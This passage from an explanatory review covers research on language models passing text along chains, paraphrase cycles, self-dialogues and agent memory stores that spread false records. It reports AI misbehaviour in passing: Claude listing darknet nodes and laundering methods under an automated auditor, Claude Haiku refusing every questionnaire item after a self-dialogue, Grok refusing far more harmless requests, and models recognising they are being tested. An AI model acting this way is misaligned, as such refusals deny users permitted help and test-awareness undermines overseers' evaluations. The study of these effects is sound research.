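Suppose the clinic's summaries pass down a chain with *I* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.3 for positivity. The resting point is 0.42 / 0.7, or 0.6. A summary that starts at −0.4 reaches 0.30 after 50 steps, 0.51 after 100 and 0.57 after 150. One that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.69, 0.63 and 0.61 at the same points. The distance to 0.6 shrinks by 70% every 50 steps.

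The change at each step can be tiny. If the pull is equally strong at every step, a model that removes just 2.4% of the remaining distance each time will remove 70% of it in 50 steps. The gloomy summary would gain only 0.024 in its first rewrite, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between two answers. But a model that made the whole change in its first rewrite and then copied faithfully would produce the same line, so the regression can't distinguish a slow drift from a sudden jump. It estimates only where a chain is heading and how much the starting point matters.

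A slope above 1 would mean that differences between texts grow, with gloomy summaries becoming gloomier and cheerful ones more cheerful. Perez and colleagues found slopes between −1 and 1 for all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, which suggests that texts return to a default rather than drifting without limit. This test is fairly easy to pass, since even a slope of 0.95 would count as an attractor. As a further check, the researchers estimated the resting points from the first ten steps alone, and found that the texts at step 50 had generally shifted towards them.

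### What changed in the texts

Toxicity fell quickly to a narrow range near zero, and its attractors were significantly stronger than those for the other three properties. This estimate depends heavily on a few texts, because the five social media comments were the only starting texts the researchers picked for their range of toxicity. A repeat with 100 starting texts gave similar results, though only for Llama3-8B.

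GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. A developer who knows only that chains have a default length therefore can't predict whether a particular chain will shorten or lengthen a text.

Positivity changed little when the models rephrased the texts and more under the two freer instructions. With both Llama models, the texts separated into a positive group and a negative group. A straight line can have only one resting point, which may then lie between the groups, where there are few texts. The average would hide this split. At the clinic, someone relying on it might expect a mildly positive summary when the likely outcome was either a very positive or a very negative one.

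The clearest case of growth occurred in some chains where Mistral-7B had to continue a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players. One chain went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 it consisted of little except hashtags with short descriptions. The researchers removed the hashtags before calculating their main results, because a few extremely long texts would have distorted the averages, and discussed them separately. The mechanism is probably the same as in repetitive reasoning traces, in that a text ending in a list of hashtags makes another hashtag the most likely continuation. A chain can therefore return to its default on four measured properties while something nobody planned to measure keeps growing.

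Combining models didn't reliably average their tendencies. When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns, the text often settled between the points each model reached alone, but not always.

### Why freer instructions pull harder

The instruction to "continue" a text produced the strongest attractors, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". The estimated gap in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was between 0.22 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

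One starting text was a furious online comment by a Vietnam veteran, telling an opponent they were no friend and calling them arrogant and hypocritical. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the text was still about someone ending a friendship over an accusation of lying, but it read like a calm, formal letter. When the instruction was "take inspiration", the chain ended in advice about empathy and authentic relationships, and when it was "continue", the chain ended in a tribute to a dead friend whose kindness would live on.

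The instructions differ in how much they require each copy to preserve. Rephrasing is supposed to keep the meaning, so each copy still contains the quarrel. A continuation only has to follow from the text before it, and the next step receives the continuation without the original. After one step, the veteran's comment is therefore replaced in the input by whatever the model tends to write next.

The "continue" and "rephrase" tasks differ in more than the freedom they give the model, so Perez and colleagues ran a test that varied only the freedom. They told Llama3-8B to write a new text inspired by the old one with "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Length was probably an exception because a request for minor changes concerns the content and leaves the length open.

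Higher temperatures also strengthened the pull in Llama3-8B, but only for "rephrase" and "take inspiration". This is compatible with the theory that low temperatures exaggerate a bias, because strength measures how thoroughly the chain loses its starting point, not how extreme its resting point is. More random writing can erase the original faster and still lead to a moderate resting point.

To test whether the defaults come from the training that turns a model into an assistant, the researchers also compared the base versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, which had only been through pretraining, with the versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning lowered the resting point for length and raised the one for difficulty. The resting points for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, so pretraining alone was enough to give these models a default of polite text. But tuning strengthened the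 pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggest this is because people agree about avoiding insults but disagree about how difficult a text should be. That is plausible, but two models are too few to test it.

### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Rephrasing preserved much of the tone in these chains, but repeating it can still make the wording repetitive. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase human-written English sentences 15 times in succession and found that the chains tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini started from a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh round the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", in the eighth it "acts as a protection" and in the ninth it "serves as a safeguard".

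The researchers compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each paraphrase and the one two steps earlier. On English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

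A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, so establishing a cycle requires comparing neighbouring steps too. In a test that instructed GPT-4o mini to vary the grammar, versions two steps apart differed by an average of 0.33, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so the model was making large changes at each step and largely undoing them at the next.

The instruction to paraphrase helps explain this. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model can't keep repeating the version it is most likely to produce. If A and B are its two most likely versions, it tends to paraphrase A as B and B as A. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by also showing the model the previous version and requiring a text that differed from both. The chains then repeated every three steps. Other reversible tasks also produced two-step cycles, including translating back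 and forth between two languages (a score of 0.87) and polishing a text (0.86).

The cycles were hard to break and continued even when the researchers switched at random between four instructions or alternated between four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense.

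The design made cycles more likely because the models produced ten candidates at each step and the researchers used the most probable one as the next input. In iterated learning theory, this makes the chain a maximiser, meaning that it always takes the most probable option, whatever the model would do by itself. Choosing a candidate at random reduced the periodicity and preserved most of the meaning. Choosing the least probable one also reduced the periodicity but damaged the meaning more. Someone who accepts a chatbot's first answer is closer to the random procedure, so the published scores probably overstate how regularly everyday paraphrasing would cycle.

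Unlike the resting points for tone and length, these cycles depend on the starting text. A chain that starts with a sentence about the filibuster ends up cycling between two sentences about the filibuster. The wording becomes less varied, but the original information remains.

### Which details survive

The measures so far describe a whole text. Psychologists who study chains of people more often track which details get passed on. Derex and colleagues list several patterns from this work: people favour negative information over positive, social over nonsocial, and details that fit a stereotype over those that don't.

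Such experiments often use two versions of a story with one detail changed. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, one story was about an outbreak of disease in a hospital, and the disgusting version named contaminated faeces as the likely source. The 1,080 participants were in chains of three people, which is the usual length and enough to reveal this kind of bias. Small preferences can also add up along a chain. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* reports that the number of attributes matching gender stereotypes rose significantly from the start of the chains to the end as people passed on information.

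Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier human studies in five preregistered experiments (*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*). The model favoured content that was negative, social, threat-related or consistent with gender stereotypes. It also favoured biologically counterintuitive content (ideas that violate expectations about living things). They conclude that such content is probably common in the training data, and warn that models could magnify people's taste for information that is appealing but not necessarily useful.

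A preference of this sort can compound when a text is summarised repeatedly. Suppose a report on the booking trial has ten favourable and ten unfavourable details, and a model keeps 90% of the favourable ones in each summary but only 80% of the others. The first summary has nine favourable details and eight unfavourable ones, which looks balanced. After five summaries the favourable share is 64%, and after ten it is 76%, although only four or five details are left. This happens without the model adding anything false, and each round of summarising shifts the balance only slightly.

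This calculation assumes that the model deletes details and adds none. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotional tone of ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable, which seems to conflict with a preference for negative details. The results probably differ because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, whereas the later study also considered newly invented material and had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the retellings. A model could keep the negative details and add enough comforting material to balance them.

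The same distinction may explain how a model in the chains run by Perez and colleagues can keep negative details and still write positive text. Someone checking the clinic's summaries would need to look at both the details and the tone, because the summaries could keep every complaint while their conclusions become more cheerful.

### A hundred steps with a newer model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a more recent model than those in the chains above. They told each copy to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. Finally, they asked the model to share the result with a human reader. The table gives some of the averages before that final step.

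| What the researchers tracked | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Details from a news article about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the article | 195 words | About 50 words |
| Spread of certainty across ten texts (scale of 0 to 10) | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Viewpoints in a balanced text on data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Copies of that text that acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Intensity of the most emotional post (scale of 1 to 7) | 6.75 | 3.65 |

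The certainty experiment gives the best evidence of a default. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative texts became more confident and the confident ones more tentative, until all scored close to 4.4. The gap between the five more tentative texts and the other five shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. In the regression used by Perez and colleagues, this would correspond to a slope of about 0.08, meaning that a text's starting level had very little effect on its final level.

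Hedges in the news article, such as a remark that costs were "likely to increase", had a half-life of a single step, which the researchers describe as "certainty inflation". Chains don't generally make claims more certain, however, since the confident texts about sweeteners became more tentative. Losing a hedge makes one claim sound firmer, but the overall tone of a text can move either way.

The text on data privacy started with three viewpoints, each attributed to people who held it. By the end of the chains, the text tended to present the issue as a set of principles or factors, often in a list. It became only slightly more prescriptive. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a viewpoint as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so some of the measured loss of viewpoints may be due to the texts getting shorter.

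The chains showed little political tilt. In texts with four arguments about new housing or a controversial campus speaker, they preserved 19% of the key ideas from arguments in favour and 20% from arguments against. Persuasiveness mattered more, with 25% preserved from arguments that people find strong and 14% from weak ones. This advantage largely disappeared when the chains passed on each argument by itself. The average covers only two issues, so it could miss opposite leanings on others.

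All the emotional posts became calmer, but their final intensities still ranged from 1.06 to 3.65. The post that started as the second most emotional ended up calmer than one that had started far below it. Each starting level had only one post, so the wording may have mattered as much as the initial intensity.

Another set of posts expressed one emotion each. After 100 steps, a model acting as judge still labelled 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. Hope remained in 32% of the hopeful posts and mostly turned into joy in the rest. Disgust remained in only 4% of the disgusted posts. The final instruction to write for a human then changed the anxious posts more than the 100 steps had, reducing the share labelled anxious from 96% to 27%, usually by turning anxiety into hope.

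For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the original or the version that came out of the chain. Correct answers to questions about the news article fell from 81% to 42%. Readers noticed that the chain's version was less informative, and their support for the library project didn't change significantly. They found the chain's versions of the sweetener texts more credible, whether the original was tentative (from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale) or confident (from 3.42 to 4.31). They found its versions of the emotional posts less genuine, and its versions of the arguments about the campus speaker much less balanced.

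The credibility result is less alarming than it appears. The researchers deliberately wrote extreme originals, with phrases such as "biological certainty", so almost any editing would have made them sound more reasonable. The experiment also had no group that read the output of the first step, so it can't show how much of the effect came from repetition.

### How much comes from the instructions

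If a final request can turn anxiety into hope, the earlier instructions may also cause some of what looks like a model's own tendency. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole field in an audit of 576 simulations in which language models interact. Six recent models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents towards the result under study. The models agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

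The auditors repeated another research group's telephone game, in which 15 agents had been told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". They ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it and 100 with an instruction to make the message as inaccurate as possible. The message lost its meaning significantly faster without the request for accuracy than with it. The difference between the chains with no accuracy instruction and those with the instruction to be inaccurate was not significant, but a *p*-value of 0.079 is weak grounds for treating the two as equal.

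*The PIMMUR Principles* presents this as a reported phenomenon vanishing under better conditions. That phenomenon was the chain's apparent accuracy, so the repeat strengthens the case for distortion. The repeat also agrees with the finding by Perez and colleagues that a text drifts further from its starting point under looser instructions. The instruction "rephrase this text without modifying its meaning" limits drift in much the same way as a request for accuracy.

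The criticism applies more strongly to *Lost Before Translation*. Asking a model for "the important parts" means asking it to leave things out, and doing so 100 times in a row will produce a short text. The shrinking article therefore reveals little about what the model would do under another instruction. The choice of what to drop is more informative, because the instruction did not call for keeping the name of the city and discarding the hedges. The convergence in certainty is also hard to attribute to the wording, since the same request made some texts firmer and others more tentative.

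No instruction is completely neutral, and even "relay the message" suggests some degree of care. But when Perez and colleagues reworded each of their three instructions in five ways for Llama3-8B, they got similar resting points and strengths. Changing the task had a much larger effect, so a developer can't assume that a model's resting point for paraphrasing also holds for summarising.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also objects that the models in telephone-game studies, including the one by Perez and colleagues, only reword the text in front of them. People take in a message, connect it with what they already believe and retell it from memory. This is a good reason not to treat the chains as simulations of human gossip. A model with the whole text in its context is more like the people in Kirby's experiment who could look at the drawing they were copying. The objection matters less for studies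 of the models' own behavior, which the audit exempts from its principles.

There is still little evidence from recent models. Gemini 3.0 Flash also returned to a default, but the property measured was certainty, which Perez and colleagues didn't test. Emotional posts became calmer, which resembles the earlier fall in toxicity but doesn't replicate it. The findings on two-step paraphrase cycles, base and tuned models, and the five human-like content biases all come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and even the 2026 repeat of the telephone game used GPT-3.5.

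Newer models often recognise an experiment, which complicates testing. When the auditors showed the instructions from published simulations to six models from 2026, the models correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. In a smaller pilot with earlier models such as GPT-4o, the figure was 50.8%.

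## Models in conversation with themselves

A self-dialogue is a conversation between two instances of the same model. Each instance receives everything that either has written so far, unlike a copy in a text chain. A program gives both an instruction, supplies an opening message such as "Hello!", and then passes each reply to the other instance as if a user had sent it. The two have the same weights and usually the same instructions, so they usually differ only in which messages are labeled as the user's.

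Without a bottleneck, the opening message can still directly influence the sixtieth. Each message is a result of the conversation so far and an example for the rest of it. Language models readily continue patterns in their context, and in a self-dialogue the same model wrote nearly all of that context.

However, imitating the history isn't enough to amplify a trait. Suppose two copies of the clinic's chatbot discuss the booking trial. The conversation starts with one cheerful message and one gloomy one, and each new message copies the tone of an earlier message picked at random. Over many conversations, the average share of cheerful messages stays at one half. Individual conversations vary widely, and by the sixtieth message any number of cheerful messages from 1 to 59 is equally likely. The earliest messages matter most because each makes up a larger share of the history when the next message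 is written. Imitation alone therefore gives different conversations different mixes of tone. If nearly all of them end up with a similar mix, something else must be causing it, such as the prompt or a tendency in the model.

### From philosophy to silence

Anthropic described conversations of this kind in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that reports the developer's tests of the model. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, or with strings of emoji or blank space in place of text.

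In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times. "Eternal" averaged 54 uses per conversation and "love" 53. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about 90% of the total across all 200. As in the text chain that filled up with hashtags, each repetition probably made the next one more likely.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training. In one variation of the experiment, the instances could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence. These later stages therefore appeared mainly when the program kept the conversation going.

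The other variation came from automated safety tests, which gave the model a specific task or role. About 13% of these conversations still reached the state within 50 turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude's early messages listed darknet nodes and ways to launder cryptocurrency, but its late messages were short Buddhist phrases.

### Where debates end up

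Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for characteristic endpoints in models from several developers. In each debate, two instances discussed one of 20 controversial topics, such as tuition-free college or school uniforms, for 20 turns. One was instructed to support a proposal and the other to oppose it.

To compare the debates, the researchers used a program that turns each message into 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic, which left mainly the differences in how the models wrote. The final messages of a model's debates then form a cloud of points, its endpoint region. The separation score for model *A* is

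*S*(*A*) = *d*²(*A*, *B*) / *W*(*A*)

where *W*(*A*) is the average squared distance of *A*'s endpoints from their own centre, *B* is the model with the nearest endpoints, and *d*²(*A*, *B*) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of *A* and an endpoint of *B*. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as evidence that a model has a region of its own.

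That threshold is too low to test anything. If *D* is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, then

*d*²(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + *D*²

so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The score also rewards a compact cloud. According to the published figures, the centre of Gemini Flash's region is closer to its nearest neighbour's (*D*² = 0.08) than Nemotron's is (0.12), but Gemini Flash scores far higher because its *W* is only a fifth as large.

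Other checks give better support, and the models do seem to have different endpoint regions, although these are broad. When Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model, the groups were weakly separated, at 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, but random groupings were almost never separated as well. The conversations moved apart according to the model that wrote them even when both instances had the neutral role of "discussant". Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. For five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start, so they were not merging into a single conversation.

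The way the models debated changed more uniformly. Agreement, which a judge model scored from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, even though the debaters had opposing roles. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vocabulary became less varied, and the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models repeated much of the previous turn's wording, while Grok and Claude repeated far less.

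After each turn, the researchers asked the instances how strongly they agreed with statements about the topic. In the neutral role, each model's agreement settled at its own level and did not keep moving towards the extremes. Grok 4.1 was fairly supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was below the midpoint. A model talking to itself can therefore become much more agreeable and repetitive without its opinions becoming more extreme.

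### Unequal partners

Ko and Geiping also paired different models, which shows how much a partner's messages affect where a model ends up. They compared each model's endpoint with the one it had reached on the same topic when talking to itself. Pull measures how far the model moved along the line between the two models' usual endpoints, from 0 if the partner had no effect in that direction to 1 if the model ended up level with its partner's usual endpoint.

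Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that pairing more than the model itself. Claude Haiku had five partners. It moved four of them clearly more than they moved it, while it and Qwen 3.5 moved each other about equally. This resembles the result from mixed chains of learners, where those with stronger biases prevailed.

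Across 17 pairings, the distance between the two models' endpoints shrank by 24% on average. It shrank by 68% for the two small GPT models, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash stayed as far apart as before. Endpoints also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's region, but only slightly more than ordinary variation between topics would produce.

Specific habits spread in the same way. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more often with it than with copies of themselves. In a debate on mobile phones in schools, it wrote that the two sides had moved from debate to collaboration and asked whether they had tested their consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised the observation and began to analyse the conversation too. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite opened with mild appreciation and GPT-4o mini returned it. By the later turns they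 were exchanging compliments in nearly fixed phrases and had mostly stopped discussing uniforms.

### Stated beliefs after sixty messages

A long self-dialogue can also change how a model later answers unrelated questions. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message dialogues with each of seven models. They told each model in the prompt that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, with "complete freedom to explore any topic". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the dialogues into six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, which cover meditative language and reduction to symbols, as the spiritual state.

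Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this state in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly remained in earlier phases, though some of their conversations got stuck in other ways. One Grok dialogue turned into a court case about flooding, in which message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket". A GPT-4.1 nano dialogue went from a poem to a myth about the poem, and then to instructions for putting it in a PDF.

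The researchers next gave the models two questionnaires with the finished dialogue still in context. The first measures whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. After the dialogues, the models' scores rose on all four scales and moved closer to the human average. On the second, which has 42 questions about topics such as truth, morality and nature, the models moved towards relative truth, moral relativism, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanation.

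Some of this came from the prompt, but the conversation added to it. On the first questionnaire, the sentence "You are an AI agent" had no clear effect on its own. Scores were higher after the full prompt, and higher again after a dialogue. On the second, the dialogue changed more answers than the prompt alone did, and changed them by more. It is unclear how typical the changes on the second questionnaire are, because the researchers gave it after only one dialogue per model. A single conversation about the universe as a living whole could have shifted a model's answers on conscious nature even if its dialogues usually lead elsewhere.

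Claude Haiku 4.5 is missing from the belief results. It answered all 42 questions in the second questionnaire with no dialogue in context, but none after a self-dialogue. In one refusal, it wrote that the conversation had established that it lacked privileged access to the truth about its own nature, and that it would not go back to "performing certainty". The self-dialogue seems to have turned the model's caution into a reason to refuse every question.

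Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that dialogue made models respond more safely to harmful requests, especially when the dialogue had reached the spiritual state. But Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek produced most of the dialogues that reached it, while Grok and GPT-4.1 nano produced most of the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the state from differences between the models. For DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers, which suggests that spiritual content isn't necessary. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests after its dialogues as before them.

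### Reports of experience without a partner

Models in self-dialogue often describe themselves as having experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested whether a single instance would do the same. Their prompt told the model to focus on its own focus and to "continuously feed output back into input". After the model replied once, they asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Another model judged whether the answer reported an experience.

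Each model also answered the same question in three comparison conditions. In one, the model first wrote a history of the Roman Empire, and in another it first wrote down ideas about consciousness. In the third, it received only the question. The table shows the share of answers that reported an experience, with 50 trials for each model and condition.

| Model | Question only | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Focus on focus |
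|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

For most of these models, writing about consciousness was not enough to produce the reports. But the self-referential prompt both directed attention inward and told the models to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", which discourages the standard disclaimer about how AI systems work. The comparison prompts had no such restriction, so some of the difference may come from an instruction about style. The effect persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt.

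In a further experiment, Berg and colleagues weakened or strengthened features inside Llama 3.3 70B that are associated with deception and role play. After the self-referential prompt, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with these features weakened and in 16% with them strengthened. They argue that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, rather than when it claims to be. The experiment doesn't explain why a loop would strengthen such claims, because each trial contained only one reply before the question. It does show that a prompt can produce them without a gradual build-up.

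A model's statements about its own consciousness can also change greatly with context. The Claude Opus 4 system card includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare. The model expressed uncertainty by default, but simple differences in prompting led it to declare that it was a person or to describe itself as a pattern-matching system. An early remark in a self-dialogue could therefore have a large effect on later ones.

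### Why the conversations move

Ko and Geiping repeat an explanation they credit to the writer Scott Alexander (2025), that each instance reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the small increases compound. If every message were 5% warmer than the one before, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as warm as the first.

A conversation that was returning to a default, as the text chains did, would also get warmer at every turn if it started below that default. If each message closed a tenth of the distance to a resting point of 10, warmth would rise from 1 to 1.9, 2.7 and then 3.4. Early in a conversation, this is hard to distinguish from compounding. A conversation that starts hostile would help distinguish them, because it should become more hostile if the instances intensify whatever they receive, but warmer if they return to a friendly default.

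The debates come close to providing this test. In the first three turns, they scored higher on negativity (0.31) than on positivity (0.16). By the last three turns, negativity had fallen to 0.13 and positivity had risen to 0.48. If models intensified whatever tendency a conversation began with, the debates should have become more negative. Alexander's explanation could still hold if it applies only to positive tendencies, but then it assumes that the models already favour warmth, which is what it was meant to explain.

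Models do reflect their partners. When Ko and Geiping changed only a model's partner, the model wrote differently. But almost every endpoint in the mixed pairs lay between the model's own usual endpoint and its partner's, so on this measure the models adopted part of their partner's manner without exaggerating it. The flattery between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite looks more like compounding, but it is a single illustrative case.

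The prompt is a serious alternative explanation. Telling an AI that it is talking to another AI and may discuss anything makes the nature of AI an obvious subject, and the results from Berg and colleagues show that a few sentences can have a large effect. But the prompt alone doesn't explain where the conversations end, since the same prompt led to meditative language in DeepSeek's dialogues and a flood case in one of Grok's. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the spiritual state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt. That is hard to accept because three of their seven models mostly didn't reach that state, and all the main dialogues used the same prompt.

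The lack of a task also matters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept their prompt for DeepSeek but replaced the opening "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. None of the three resulting dialogues reached the spiritual state, while all five that opened with a greeting did. This is the most direct test of the idea, but it covers only a few conversations with one model. In safety tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached the state even when it had a task. The lack of a task also doesn't explain why the conversations turn to spiritual themes rather than other subjects.

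Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares how successive versions of Claude talk to themselves. Each model held 200 conversations of 30 turns, using variants of one open-ended instruction. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, as it did in Ko and Geiping's debates. Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience.

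The endings also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.1 finished 32% of its conversations in the spiritual state, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the instances kept returning to their inability to stop. In some conversations, the instances began with a small task they had invented but abandoned it within a few turns. Only the model changed between setups, so training must largely determine where the conversations end up.

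These results seem to contradict the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches the spiritual state, but the studies used different prompts and definitions. In its comparison, Anthropic described the state as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quieter endings, such as a Sonnet 4.5 dialogue that closed with "peaceful silence". Newer Claude models may no longer reach the most extravagant form of the state but still reach a milder one.

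A character learned in training doesn't fully explain these conversations, because it doesn't account for how gradually they change. Claude Opus 4 reported experience in every trial when Berg and colleagues simply asked, so that tendency was strong before any loop began. But its conversations with itself opened with polite questions and took many turns to reach chants and silence, and those it could end usually stopped before then. Most likely, training sets the direction, and the growing transcript takes the conversation further than a single reply would go.

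To test this, researchers would need to interrupt the loop partway through. They could replace the earlier messages with neutral text of the same length, as Huang and colleagues did for faulty replies, and check whether the next message returns to an ordinary tone. Lopez-Sola and colleagues built a suitable control from 59 turns of Wikipedia prose, but they used it only to measure responses to harmful requests.

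## Notes and lessons a model stores for itself

When a self-dialogue ends, its transcript normally stops affecting the model, unless some of it is saved in a memory store. Many such stores belong to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and often use software tools. Agents store facts about users, summaries of past sessions, lessons about how to do a job and sometimes a description of their own character. The notes an agent retrieves shape its next piece of work, which leads to new notes.

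At the clinic, the stored note "booking trial: success" might lead the chatbot to recommend extending the system. If it saves the recommendation too, the next search may return both notes. They look like two pieces of evidence, but the recommendation is based entirely on the first note.

Some systems only add notes to the store, while others also let the model edit, merge and delete them. Research on training data similarly distinguishes adding generated text to older data from replacing the older data with it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that errors in a rewritten store build up and persist, whereas an error in a fixed database affects only the retrieval that returns it. They expect repeated summaries to distort facts, and agents to reinforce poor ways of working. Their paper is conceptual, so evidence for these claims has to come from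 other studies.

### How a false record spreads

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a growing store small enough to follow record by record. The store started with ten records of one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a made-up company, and some of the records had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, gave them to a model with a plain question about the figure, and added the answer to the store. The prompt didn't warn that records might be wrong, and the model couldn't know the figure from its training.

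Let *f* be the share of false records and *n* the number of records in the store. The copy probability is the chance that the model gives a false answer when a certain number of the eight retrieved records are false. If *G* is the average of this probability over all the draws the store could produce, then the expected change in *f* with each answer is roughly

(*G* − *f*) / *n*

The paper's introduction defines *n* as the number of records retrieved per step, but the equations make sense only if *n* is the size of the store. The paper uses a separate symbol, *k*, for the number retrieved, which was 8.

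The share of false records in the store tends to rise when the model's rate of false answers is higher than that share. Early answers change the share much more than late ones. If nine of the first ten records are false, the next answer moves the share from 90% to either 82% or 91%. Once the store holds 159 records, one more answer changes it by less than a percentage point.

When few records are false, a draw of eight rarely contains more than one false record, and it contains exactly one with a probability of about 8*f*. Let γ₁ be the probability that the model copies the false record in such a draw. The model then gives a false answer with a probability of about 8*f* × γ₁, which is greater than *f* if γ₁ is greater than 1/8, the rate for a model that repeats one of the eight records at random. Above this threshold, the false record spreads because it has more influence than its share of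 the evidence, while correct answers gradually dilute it if γ₁ is lower.

To test the threshold on real facts, Chen and colleagues took 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata and planted the name of another real capital. In runs that began with 10% false records, comparing the copy probability with 1/8 correctly identified whether false records grew or declined in 353 of 360 cases. They measured the copy probability during those same runs, so the result confirms that the threshold separates growth from decline, but it wasn't a forecast from separate data.

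Models were less likely to copy a false version of a fact they knew well. When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. For invented facts, they repeated the false version 100% of the time. The made-up company example therefore overstates the danger for well-known facts, but it may fairly represent ordinary notes, since models don't learn about things like the clinic's booking trial in training either.

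### Two extremes and a misleading average

Most runs ended with a store that was either largely true or almost entirely false. The 220 runs used five open-weight models, and each run started with nine false records out of ten. The final share of false records was at most 31% in 39 runs, at least 51% in 173, and in between in the other 8. The low group averaged 16% false records and the high group 95%. The mean for all 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 ended within ten percentage points of it.

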